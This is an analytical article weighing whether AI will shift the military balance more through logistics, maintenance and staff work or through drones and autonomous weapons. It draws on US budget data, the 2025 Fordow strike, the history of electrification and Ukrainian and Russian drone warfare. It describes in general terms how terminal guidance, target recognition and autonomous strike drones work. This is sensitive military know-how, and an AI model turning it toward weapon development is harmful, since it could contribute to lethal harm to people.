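# AI in military logistics, maintenance and staff work, and its effect on the balance of power

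## What support work is, and what would count as a shift in the military balance

Support work is the supply, transport, maintenance, intelligence processing, planning and administration that enable combat. Soldiers call it the "tail" and call the combat units it serves the "tooth". Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into both. Most public debate is about the tooth, especially drone swarms and autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Others argue that AI will matter more in the tail. The dispute is about the military balance, meaning the relative ability of two or more states to win, deter or sustain a war against each other.

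### How a modern force divides

The United States publishes enough detail to measure the split between combat and support. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), major combat units, such as army brigades, aircraft carriers and fighter squadrons, hold about a third of American military personnel. They account for about a quarter of operation and support costs, the day-to-day expense of running the armed forces. Most of the rest goes to units that move, supply and repair things for them, or to overhead such as recruiting and basic training. CBO reports the size of each type of unit both alone and with its share of support and overhead.

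| Unit | People in the unit | People including support and overhead | Yearly cost alone | Yearly cost including support and overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured brigade | 4,040 | 16,330 | $690 million | $3,160 million |
| F-16 squadron (12 aircraft) | 420 | 1,260 | $80 million | $270 million |
| MQ-9 Reaper drone squadron (12 aircraft) | 380 | 1,020 | $70 million | $220 million |
| Arleigh Burke destroyer | 350 | 710 | $80 million | $180 million |

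About three people support each soldier in an armoured brigade. A drone squadron needs nearly as many people as a fighter squadron, although its aircraft carry no crew.

The line between combat and support is partly a matter of definition. CBO counts tanker and cargo-aircraft squadrons as major combat units, although refuelling and transport are support work. It also counts everyone in an F-16 squadron as combat personnel, although most of the 420 people in a twelve-aircraft squadron keep the jets working. Both choices make the combat share look larger than it is.

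The Department of Defense's manpower tables divide personnel differently, into "forces" and "infrastructure". Its estimates for fiscal 2026 put infrastructure at 29% of the Army, 39% of the Marine Corps, 47% of the Space Force, 48% of the Air Force and 52% of the Navy, or about 40% across the five services, including reservists and civilians. That is well below the two-thirds that CBO's figures imply, mainly because support units that deploy with a brigade, such as truck companies, count as "forces". Infrastructure also covers varied work. Central training accounts for about 275,000 people and central logistics for about 118,000, so software that improves supply and repair would leave much of it unchanged.

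CBO estimated in 2025 that operation and support takes about 60% of the defence budget. That figure includes the pay of combat troops, so it is higher than the cost of the tail, though the two are often confused. If combat units account for a quarter of operation and support spending, about 45% of the budget is left for support, overhead and the health care of retired personnel. The operation and support share may be lower for 2026, because the $961 billion request that CBO examined in *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) included $113 billion from a separate act of Congress, most of it for acquisition. Operating and support costs are a larger share of the lifetime cost of a single weapon system, at roughly 70% according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. That figure includes repair parts, depot work, contractors and personnel (GAO, 2026).

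### One air strike, traced backwards

At about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June 2025, an American B-2 stealth bomber dropped two 30,000-pound bombs on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Seven B-2s, each with a crew of two, dropped fourteen such bombs on two nuclear sites that night. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the operation hours later at a press conference, which Iran Watch reproduces in *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025). The operation needed more people than the fourteen who flew the bombers, and working back from the release of the first bomb shows who they were.

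The first kind of support is fuel. The bombers flew 18 hours to the target and refuelled several times on the way. More than 125 aircraft took part, including what Caine called "dozens and dozens of air refueling tankers". By CBO's averages, a dozen KC-135 tankers draw on about 1,920 people, including support and overhead.

Before that, mechanics had to get the bombers ready. Alder (2025), in *509th Maintenance Group Soars to Daedalian Trophy Victory*, an award announcement from the bombers' home base in Missouri, reports that 1,683 maintainers performed more than 38,000 maintenance actions and 4,700 repairs to the stealth system for 957 flights, or about forty maintenance actions per flight. Each bomber also goes periodically to a depot in California for a full overhaul. Without it, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *B-2 ‘Spirit of Ohio’ Returns to Fleet*, the aircraft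 would lose its stealth and run a much higher risk of structural failure. CBO counts only two squadrons of eight B-2s, so one bomber out of service is a sixteenth of the force.

Repair in turn depends on spare parts. The Missouri maintainers had faced a fleet-wide battery shortage and nearly ended it by working out how to repair batteries at the base. There is a much larger gap, of $14 billion, in the Air Force's overall supply of aircraft parts, according to *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say* (Stassis, 2026).

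The final phase of planning took weeks. Staffs had to send decoy bombers west over the Pacific, time the cruise missiles from a submarine, and bring escorts, tankers and bombers together in narrow airspace with almost no radio traffic.

*'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* (Lopez, 2025), an account from the Pentagon's news service, traces the bomb and the intelligence behind it to 2009, when an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency saw photographs of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. He and one colleague studied the site for about fifteen years. They concluded that the United States had no weapon that could reach the plant, and worked with industry to develop one through hundreds of test shots.

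Neither Caine nor Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth credited AI with any of this. But software could be used in this chain to search imagery, schedule tankers, forecast which parts will run short, and compare plans. Patient analysis revealed that the right bomb did not exist, and no improvement in supply or staff work could have replaced building it.

### Three kinds of AI

"AI" covers several technologies, and arguments about one often fail for another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues criticize the military debate on these grounds in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and sort the systems by what they do. Three kinds matter most for support work.

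Statistical prediction uses patterns in past sensor readings, repair records and supply data to estimate what will happen next. The US Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA) uses it for predictive maintenance, flagging aircraft parts that are likely to fail so that mechanics can replace them beforehand. Wood and colleagues point out that a failure that destroys the aircraft may also destroy the record of it, so the model has the least data on the worst failures. An enemy can also change the equipment's operating conditions, and a model trained on peacetime wear then needs new data.

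Computer vision finds and labels objects in images and video. In support work, militaries mainly use it to process intelligence, picking out vehicles, aircraft or new construction in more satellite and drone footage than analysts could watch. Platforms such as the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets, show commanders the results.

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, draft documents and operate other software. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon application, uses one to search the department's policies and find rules that overlap or conflict. The risk with these models is small errors of wording. Wood and colleagues note that a model may replace a legal term with one that means nearly the same in ordinary speech but something different in law. Since December 2025, Pentagon staff have been able to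 use commercial models for general office work through an internal portal, GenAI.mil.

Each of the three can be used in combat as well as in support. The recognition software that sorts satellite images can also guide a drone onto its target after the drone has lost contact with its operator. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who calls AI a "general-purpose enabling technology", like electricity. "AI in support work" therefore refers to a set of uses, and a state that becomes good at one use has often acquired skills and data for others.

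### Use, savings and the balance

Writers on the subject tend to conflate three claims, none of which implies the next: that militaries use AI most in support work, that AI saves the most there, and that AI changes the military balance most there.

Evidence that militaries use AI in support work is easy to find. Konkel (2026), in *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reports that nearly 200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, are already running at the agency that buys and distributes supplies for the American forces. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, describes an Army pilot of AIAM, a maintenance tool that soldiers can use to ask for repair references, record faults for a supervisor to check and look up parts in stock. These reports show that the software is in use, but not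 how much difference it makes. They also don't show how support work compares with weapons, where secrecy hides much of the activity.

Officials quoted in *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (Cohen, 2022) estimated that predictive maintenance had saved hundreds of millions of dollars and made more vehicles available. Only the second of these effects describes military capability. The battery repairs in Missouri are a small example of the difference. They saved $1.8 million, which is trivial in a defence budget, but they also nearly ended a shortage that affected the whole B-2 fleet.

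Money or time saved becomes capability only if someone turns it into forces, readiness or speed. If AI let the Army do the same work with a tenth fewer people in the support and overhead behind each armoured brigade, it would free about 1,230 people per brigade, or some 14,700 across the twelve active armoured brigades in CBO's count. That is nearly enough to man a thirteenth brigade with similarly reduced support and overhead, so a 10% saving in those staff could yield about 8% more armoured force. But the Army would have to abolish the old posts, retrain the people and buy the tanks. CBO similarly notes that cutting combat units produces savings in support only if the department eliminates the support units as well.

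The time AI saves can also be lost in smaller ways. Nicholaus Saacks, an Army official, told Federal News Network (*This AI tool could transform Army maintenance — and maybe more*, 2026) that the Army's tool is meant to relieve soldiers of administrative work "so they have more time to do the warfighting". Whether they get that time depends on their commanders. A headquarters that writes reports faster may simply write more of them, and Hooker argues in *The State of the US Army* (2026) that bloated staffs already undermine the Army's readiness for combat.

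Spending on support does not guarantee readiness. The F-35 fighter's mission-capable rate, the percentage of time aircraft can perform at least one of their assigned missions, fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). The share of time they could perform all their assigned missions fell from 38% to 25% over the same period. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) records that the cost of sustaining the aircraft kept rising. The Pentagon has since launched a $13.7 billion plan to reverse the decline in readiness.

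A gain in readiness doesn't change the military balance if the rival gains as much. For example, two air forces might each have 200 fighters, with half of them fit to fly on a given day. If AI raises availability to 60% on both sides, each can send up 120 aircraft instead of 100. If only one side improves, it can send up 20% more aircraft than its rival without buying any. The rival can still cancel that advantage by buying 40 more fighters. The extra aircraft also add little if there are too few tankers or missiles to go with them.

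The effort a country puts into modernising its forces is also a poor guide to whether the military balance has shifted. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) judged that the United States had spent more than a decade trying to modernise its forces to deter China, while the balance in the Indo-Pacific moved steadily in China's favour. It blamed budgets that favoured long development programmes over capabilities available soon.

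### Three positions

The support-first position is that AI will change the balance most by getting more forces ready, supplying them for longer and helping headquarters decide faster. The weapons-first position is that putting AI into weapons will change it more, because cheap autonomous machines alter what a force can destroy and survive. The third position is that both effects are limited by how well military organisations can absorb new technology, and that the advantage will go to whichever state adapts its budgets, procedures and personnel to AI.

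Breaking Defense's *Forget The Terminator*, an early statement of the first view from 2018, shows how easily the claims are confused. In it, American officers and experts argued that robots and AI would haul ammunition and help mechanics long before they were ready for the front line, because a depot is more orderly than a battlefield. Their forecast of which uses will come first is little guide to whether support or front-line uses will matter more once both have arrived.

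Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different kinds of war. A single night's raid on a buried target depended on a rare aircraft and a unique bomb. A war lasting months would use up parts, fuel and repair crews, so support work might decide how much of the force could keep fighting. The sides also disagree about how far rivals can copy each other's gains, and whether armed forces will turn savings into anything an enemy would notice.

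Weapons and support are hard to separate. The US Air Force is already working out how to maintain its planned AI-enabled uncrewed combat aircraft (Harper, 2026, *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*), and a larger fleet of these aircraft would require more support work. Most of the recorded savings and efficiencies come from peacetime bases with working networks, but in a major war an opponent would attack the depots, ships and data links that the software depends on. How much of the gain would survive those attacks is perhaps the hardest of these questions to settle in advance.

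## The case that AI matters most in support work

On 17 July 2024 Major Michael Kanaan told the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the US defence secretary, that he expected the "most profound AI impacts" to come "in the back-office functions, at least in the short term". Kanaan was then military deputy chief information officer of the Pentagon's main AI office. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks in *Pentagon Experts Call for More Practical AI to Manage Mundane Tasks*.

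Kanaan had in mind analysts translating documents, pilots scheduling sorties, depot staff reviewing maintenance, budget offices clearing up duplicated work and even chaplains drafting sermons. Such tasks, he said, "offer a lower barrier to entry and present less risk", since the software needs little extra training and offices don't have to change much about how they work. That is a good reason to start with these tasks, but Kanaan's qualifier leaves the longer term open.

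Alexis Bonnell, then chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the same meeting that people buried in routine work find it much harder to try anything new. "Toil eats purpose faster than mission can replace it," she said. If she is right, software that takes over routine work would not only save hours but also make it easier for a force to experiment. Neither official offered a measurement of these benefits.

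Others rank support above weapons. The Economist's *Model major-general* (2024) suggested that an AI-assisted general staff "may be more important than killer robots". A writer for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, compared the argument over killer robots to a debate about shooting from trucks that overlooks what trucks would do for supply. Anthony King, in a 2025 book on AI and war, expects armed forces to use AI "primarily to improve military understanding and intelligence".

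King drew on 126 people in defence, government, research and the technology industry in the United States, Britain and Israel. In a review of the book, Alnajar points out that some of King's evidence fits his argument badly, because Israel's Gospel system greatly increased the number of targets the military could produce in Gaza. Finding targets is intelligence work, so a supporter of the view can count Gospel as a success for AI in support. But support work then includes much of what the public means by AI weapons.

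### Moving routine tasks to machines

Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, argued that visions of drone swarms "distract from the real and immediate challenge", which is to spread AI through the whole service and "offload onerous, low-complexity tasks from humans to machines". He wrote the brief as an Air Force officer on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He doesn't expect any single use to be a silver bullet, but he expects many "bronze bullets" to add up to a military advantage.

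Sweeney argues in part that support work has spread into combat units. The Air Force cut support staff after the 1991 Gulf War, and airmen have done more of their own paperwork since. He also reports that the service was short 1,142 fighter pilots in August 2024. With pilots that scarce, saving a pilot an hour of paperwork is probably worth more than saving a clerk an hour.

Sweeney shows how the gains might arise by following an imaginary AI engineer posted to a fighter squadron. The engineer begins with the forms people fill in when they change bases, then automates the squadron's schedules and the first drafts of its mission briefings. After some months of watching crews, the engineer turns to problems closer to combat. Crews using planning software for guided bombs have to search for the inputs that will produce the effect they want, and an AI system could work backwards from the effect.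 Crews short of time plan their fuel by rules of thumb, but software could quickly show them the limits.

Sweeney separates how complex a task is from how much attention it takes. Suppose four fighters are guarding something valuable, at least two must stay on guard, and their refuelling tanker moves to an unplanned position. Someone has to work out the fuel level at which the first pair must leave to reach the tanker, fill up and return before the second pair runs low. The rules are fixed and the arithmetic is simple, but a pilot who is also flying and watching for an attack will do it slowly or guess, while a program can do it at once. People can handle less complexity as their workload rises and software doesn't have this limit, so past some level of workload the software can handle more complex tasks than the pilot.

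The engineer and the squadron are invented, so the brief explains how gains could arise but doesn't show how large they would be. Sweeney also relies on a rule, from a 2021 book chapter by four officers, that people outperform machines once a task passes a certain complexity. The officers wrote before language models could draft plans or operate other software. AI can now do much harder work, including more staff tasks and more combat tasks. Sweeney allows for combat uses, since his engineer's last problem is an intercept that killed fighter pilots, and the solution is an autonomous aircraft that takes the risk instead.

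### Electricity as the model

Sweeney takes his premise, that countries gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it, largely from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding had already worked out a military version of the idea with Allan Dafoe of the AI company DeepMind. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and requires changes in other technologies before it delivers its full benefit. Computers meet this definition, but aircraft engines have too few uses to qualify.

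They argue that such a technology affects armed forces broadly, through many applications instead of one decisive weapon. It also affects them indirectly, by making the economy behind them more productive. These effects come late because people first have to learn new skills and reorganise their work. Most of the development happens in civilian industry, so militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry should gain most.

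Their evidence is the spread of electricity through armed forces from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. Armed forces got searchlights, telephones, radio, and electric systems for aiming and firing ordinary guns. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Commentators of the time had expected electric weapons. A magazine in 1911 predicted that by the wars of 1950 guns would be as obsolete as the bow and invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores.

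Electricity affected military power indirectly, through factories. Putting an electric motor on each machine let manufacturers standardise their work and expand their plants, which led to mass production. American industry built over 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Electrification of American industry took off only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. Factory owners first used electricity as a direct substitute for central mechanical power, and Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that users of AI may be at a similar stage today. Armed forces were slow too. The US Navy could have adopted radio from 1899 but took fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The Army paid an electrician-sergeant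 about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

*Engines of power* gives dates for two of these applications, each in an early and a late case.

| Application | First military introduction | Widespread adoption | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (British fleet) | 1914 (a "patchy" British global network) | 14 years |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) | 20 years |
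| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) | 40 years |
| Electrically powered miniguns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s (United States) | 10 years |

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry explains who gained from electrification. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidised companies and became good enough at electric mines that Japan sent a delegation to its mine school in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, which its own industry could not replace when war cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans had access to its marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

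Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so the gap might have had nothing to do with electricity in particular. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which were also new in those years but had few civilian uses. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic in 1916–17, while British submarines sank fifteen there during the war. The comparison is helpful but rough, since the Baltic was Russia's home water and Britain kept only a small flotilla there.

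Ding and Dafoe conclude that people pay too much attention to AI weapons, and that AI will matter more in communications, decision support, intelligence, logistics and manufacturing. In a paper from OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues also expect the most significant effects to be indirect. They compare AI to the marine chronometer, which was built to help merchant ships navigate but also opened distant coasts to European navies. OpenAI has a commercial interest in general-purpose models mattering more than specialised ones. Many of the indirect effects its paper describes also come from faster science, such as new sensors that could find submarines, which would change the balance of power without improving supply or staff work.

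### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The history of electricity is better evidence that AI will spread through many parts of a military than that it will matter most in support work. Electricity mattered to the dreadnought, the battleship that made its predecessors obsolete, largely because it helped the crew aim and fire heavy guns at long range. Two of the four cases in the table are ways of firing guns. Someone in 1890 could have correctly predicted that electricity would spread through every part of a navy without knowing whether the engine room or the gun turret would gain more.

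Tannenberg is the most direct evidence that poor support work can lose a battle, but it too has limits. In the same weeks, the Russian army defeated a weaker opponent, Austria-Hungary, in Galicia despite much the same shortage of signals equipment. The harm done by poor communications depended on how well the opponent could exploit them.

The forecast of timing is the weakest part of the argument. Ding and Dafoe start from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, add the forty years that electricity took in the American economy, and arrive at around the 2050s. Their own dates for military technologies allow other estimates. Naval radio took 26 years to go from Hertz's demonstration of radio waves in 1888 to widespread use in 1914, and the same interval from 2012 ends in 2038. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge, in a note, some evidence that newer technologies have raised productivity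 sooner.

Evidence since 2023 is mixed. American commanders used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take this as proof that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". But in September, Canter (2026) wrote in *Automating the Action Officer* that if a revolution in office work was under way, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon". Both accounts can be true, because use in one campaign is weak evidence that adoption is nearly complete. Navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, a decade before even Britain had a working network.

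Delays in adopting AI also affect weapons. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that slow adoption in the American forces, using autonomous drones as his case study. If AI is slow to reach both combat units and depots, we can infer little from the delay about where it will matter more.

AI also differs from electricity in ways that could speed its adoption. An army that wanted telephones had to make or buy them and lay the wire, whereas a headquarters with a working network can start using a new model within days. Ding and Dafoe name autonomy as another difference. AI can do some of the work that adopting it requires, such as writing software and tidying up records, whereas a dynamo could not train electricians or redesign a factory. Dafoe later argued in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that military and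 economic competition eventually forces rivals to adopt whatever gives one of them an advantage. But competition alone may not speed adoption by much. Navies were competing fiercely before 1914 and still took years to adopt radio.

It is also unclear whether leaders in AI will keep their lead as Britain did. Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* reports that Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, agrees that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon. But he has argued that commercially driven AI could spread quickly among militaries and narrow the gaps between them. Scharre (2026) thinks this is already happening, as affordable drones and AI help smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest. These drones may be more like Russia's submarines than its telephones,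 since a state can master a single weapon without much industry behind it. Language models are harder to reconcile with Ding and Dafoe's argument. Russia lost its supply of transformers when war came, but a country that has downloaded an open language model can keep using it if it has the chips.

Ding would reply that being able to download a model doesn't guarantee using it well. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that it was still "very early days" for AI in economies and armed forces, and that the United States was better placed than China because more of its institutions can train ordinary AI engineers.

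### How small gains compound

*Power Projection and the Logistics of Modern War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says there can be no success in war without logistics. That claim doesn't show how much a force gains from slightly better logistics.

Supporters of the view can answer with arithmetic, because the stages of an air campaign multiply:

successes per day = aircraft × share fit to fly × sorties per fit aircraft × share of sorties that succeed

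A hypothetical air force has 100 aircraft, of which 60% are fit to fly. Each of those flies 1.5 sorties a day and half the sorties succeed, which gives 45 successful sorties a day. Suppose that predictive maintenance raises the share fit to fly to 66%, better scheduling of fuel, weapons and crews raises the daily sorties per aircraft to 1.65, and better intelligence and planning raise the success rate to 55%. Each of these is an improvement of a tenth, and together they raise the total to about 60 successful sorties a day, a gain of 33% with the same number of aircraft.

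| Illustrative case | Aircraft fit to fly | Sorties per fit aircraft | Share succeeding | Successes per day | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 1.5 | 50% | 45 | – |
| Only availability improves | 66 | 1.5 | 50% | 49.5 | 10% |
| All three rates improve | 66 | 1.65 | 55% | 59.9 | 33% |
| As above, but extra flying wears availability back down | 60 | 1.65 | 55% | 54.5 | 21% |
| All three could improve, but bombs suffice for only 90 sorties | 66 | 1.36 | 55% | 49.5 | 10% |

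Most of the 33% gain comes from having three separate 10% improvements, which would add up to 30% without compounding. Compounding adds the other three points, and would add more in a longer chain. Losses also compound, so if an enemy cut each rate by a tenth, successes would fall by 27%, to about 33 a day.

The result depends most on two doubtful assumptions, that the three rates are independent and that nothing else runs short. Aircraft that fly more often break down more often, and the fourth row shows how that could remove a third of the gain. In the last row, a shortage of bombs removes more than two-thirds of it. The example also assumes that the extra sorties find targets as good as the earlier ones and that the enemy doesn't adapt. The 10% improvements are assumed too, and evidence is needed to show whether AI can deliver them.

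Even if every assumption is granted, the calculation doesn't show that support matters more than weapons. A better weapon that raised the success rate from 50% to about 67% would produce the same 60 successes with no change in maintenance or scheduling. Maintenance software could at most make all 100 aircraft fit to fly every day, which would produce 75 successes. The number of aircraft has no such limit if they are cheap enough.

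### What the view predicts

If AI does matter most in support work, the record should come to show it in several ways.

- Units that use the software should have more equipment fit for use, or get more sorties and deliveries out of it, than similar units without it. Savings in hours or dollars would not be enough.
- The gains should come from many modest uses in different kinds of work. If one or two targeting programmes account for nearly all of the benefit, Sweeney's "bronze bullets" are the wrong description.
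- In a war of months, the side with better support software should keep more of its force in action, and its opponent should struggle to make up the difference with cheap autonomous weapons.

Proponents of this view disagree about timing. Kanaan and Sweeney expect results soon because routine tasks are easy to automate, while Ding and Dafoe expect the largest effects to take decades. If forces that adopted AI early are no readier by 2030, that would be strong evidence against Kanaan and Sweeney's prediction but very little against Ding and Dafoe's, since the effects they expect might not appear until the 2050s.

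Comparing countries could test Ding and Dafoe's theory sooner. The theory implies that states with weak civilian AI industries can field good autonomous drones but will fall behind in supply, intelligence and staff work, much as Russia built good submarines but could not equip its armies with telephones. If those states adopt support software as quickly as the leaders do, Ding and Dafoe are wrong about who benefits, and gains in support would do little to change the balance between rivals.

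## The case that drones and autonomous weapons matter more

People who expect drones and autonomous weapons to matter more can accept most of the case for AI in support work. They argue that better supply, repair and planning improve an existing force a little, while cheap autonomous machines change which forces can survive and fight at all.

David Petraeus, a retired American general and former head of the CIA, told the House of Lords in a September lecture that there was at present "no defence" against drone swarms and that the race to build them could determine the outcome of the war in Ukraine (Hauschild, 2026, *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*). Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has called for an "Army of Robots" and says drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *How Ukraine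 won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) credits air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming with letting Ukraine retake territory in the spring and summer of 2026 while risking fewer soldiers.

Fedorov's 95% covers drones of every kind, and people still fly most of them. It is better evidence for cheap drones than for AI.

### Why cheap machines might change the balance

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of the small first-person-view (FPV) drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The Australian Army Research Centre, which gives these figures, estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

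Such numbers matter because defences can run out. Petraeus said defenders can now bring down 90% of drones. Suppose a base can stop at most 90 drones in one raid. If the enemy sends 100, ten get through, but if it sends 200, 110 do, so doubling the attack lets eleven times as many through.

People who hold this view think large numbers of cheap drones and robots will decide who can hold ground, sea and air. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces destroyed Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar. Naval drones help Ukraine enforce a blockade, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026). *Stronger together* (2026), an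 article on swarms, reports that Iran sent thousands of larger drones against cities, airfields and oil facilities in the Middle East in early 2026. An air force gains little from raising the share of its aircraft fit to fly from 60% to 66% if drones can close its runways.

The number of trained crews limits how many drones a force can use at once, and drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine, according to The San Juan Daily Star. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it flies a preset route, according to *Stronger together*. With six people per drone, a unit of 600 can operate 100 drones. If one person could look after ten, the same unit could operate 6,000, although somebody would still have to charge, arm and repair them.

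The last part of the argument is that better support does not change how a military fights. Steckler gives the example of targeting software, which helped American forces strike Iran faster but has not "changed the nature of how America fights". Ukraine's military, which is outnumbered by Russia's, has the more radical aim of taking soldiers out of direct combat altogether.

### Terminal guidance, target recognition and swarming

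Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after it has lost contact with its operator. An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link, which Russian jammers can drown out within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck moving at 64 km/h travels about 35 to 55 metres.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its module deals with both problems. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's reach, the drone no longer needs its link to the pilot. A human has still chosen the target, so a drone with only this feature is not an autonomous weapon.

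Automatic target recognition uses computer vision to spot possible targets. A kit from another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, is about the size of a bar of soap and can pick out infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars from a kilometre away. When a pilot confirms the target, the software only saves the pilot time and effort. A drone that attacks without this confirmation is an autonomous weapon, and Steckler notes that it must also tell a wrecked vehicle from a working one and a fighter from a civilian. He also reports that the best detection models for small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

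Swarming means that a group of drones coordinates itself. Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the swarm-software company Swarmer, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that in a true swarm every drone has full information about the others and can choose its own actions, and there is no leader whose loss would stop the rest. A hundred drones flying separately to the same city are a mass attack, but not a swarm in this sense.

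### What Ukraine and Russia had fielded by late 2026

Terminal guidance has spread furthest. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. In September 2025 a Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting called it "raw, unfinished tech" and told Euromaidan Press (2025) that it struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. But Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says its large-scale use began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range "middle-strike" drones. Danylo Tsvok, who heads Ukraine's Defense AI Center, told The Strategist in August 2026 that more than 70 AI and computer vision products were in use at the front, but he did not say how many drones carried them.

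Since the spring of 2026, middle-strike drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe thinks they may prove decisive. These strikes are probably the best recent evidence that weapons matter more than AI in logistics, because burning a fuel truck can hurt an army more than scheduling software helps it. However, it is impossible to tell from videos of burning trucks how much less fuel reached the front. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that the amount of combat footage from Ukraine leads people to generalise from exceptional cases.

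Russia has the same technology. New versions of its Geran and Molniya strike drones use onboard AI to recognize targets and guide the final approach, and the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says Russian forces are already using these drones extensively.

Fully autonomous attacks are much rarer. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a manufacturer's account of a single Ukrainian test in 2024, in which ten quadcopters instructed to destroy whatever they met flew towards the front and killed two Russian soldiers. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a drone that selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

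On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Where other drones have an antenna, it had a small commercial computer made by the American company Nvidia, and its code could recognise targets such as propane tanks (Dominican Republic Post, *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'*, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera). Operators had first directed it towards a specific location, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The software therefore made only the final choice of target, but that is enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon. Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

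In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) judged in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she considered hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

Swarming lags behind. Swarmer's technology has reportedly flown more than 100,000 combat missions, but the best-described attack used only three drones. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, operators set the target and the drones then struck a Russian position at night. Steckler calls swarming immature and says that each group still flies under at least one pilot's control. He also quotes the chief executive of The Fourth Law, who described the state of swarming in January 2026 as "overstated". The chief executive's assessment carries some weight because the company sells drone autonomy and would gain from enthusiasm about it.

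### How much AI guidance improves a strike

The most cited figures in this debate come from a CSIS report by Bondar, who credits autonomous navigation with raising the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The midpoints of those ranges imply a fivefold gain. By comparison, three 10% improvements in an air campaign compound to a 33% gain, and it would take about seventeen to match the fivefold one.

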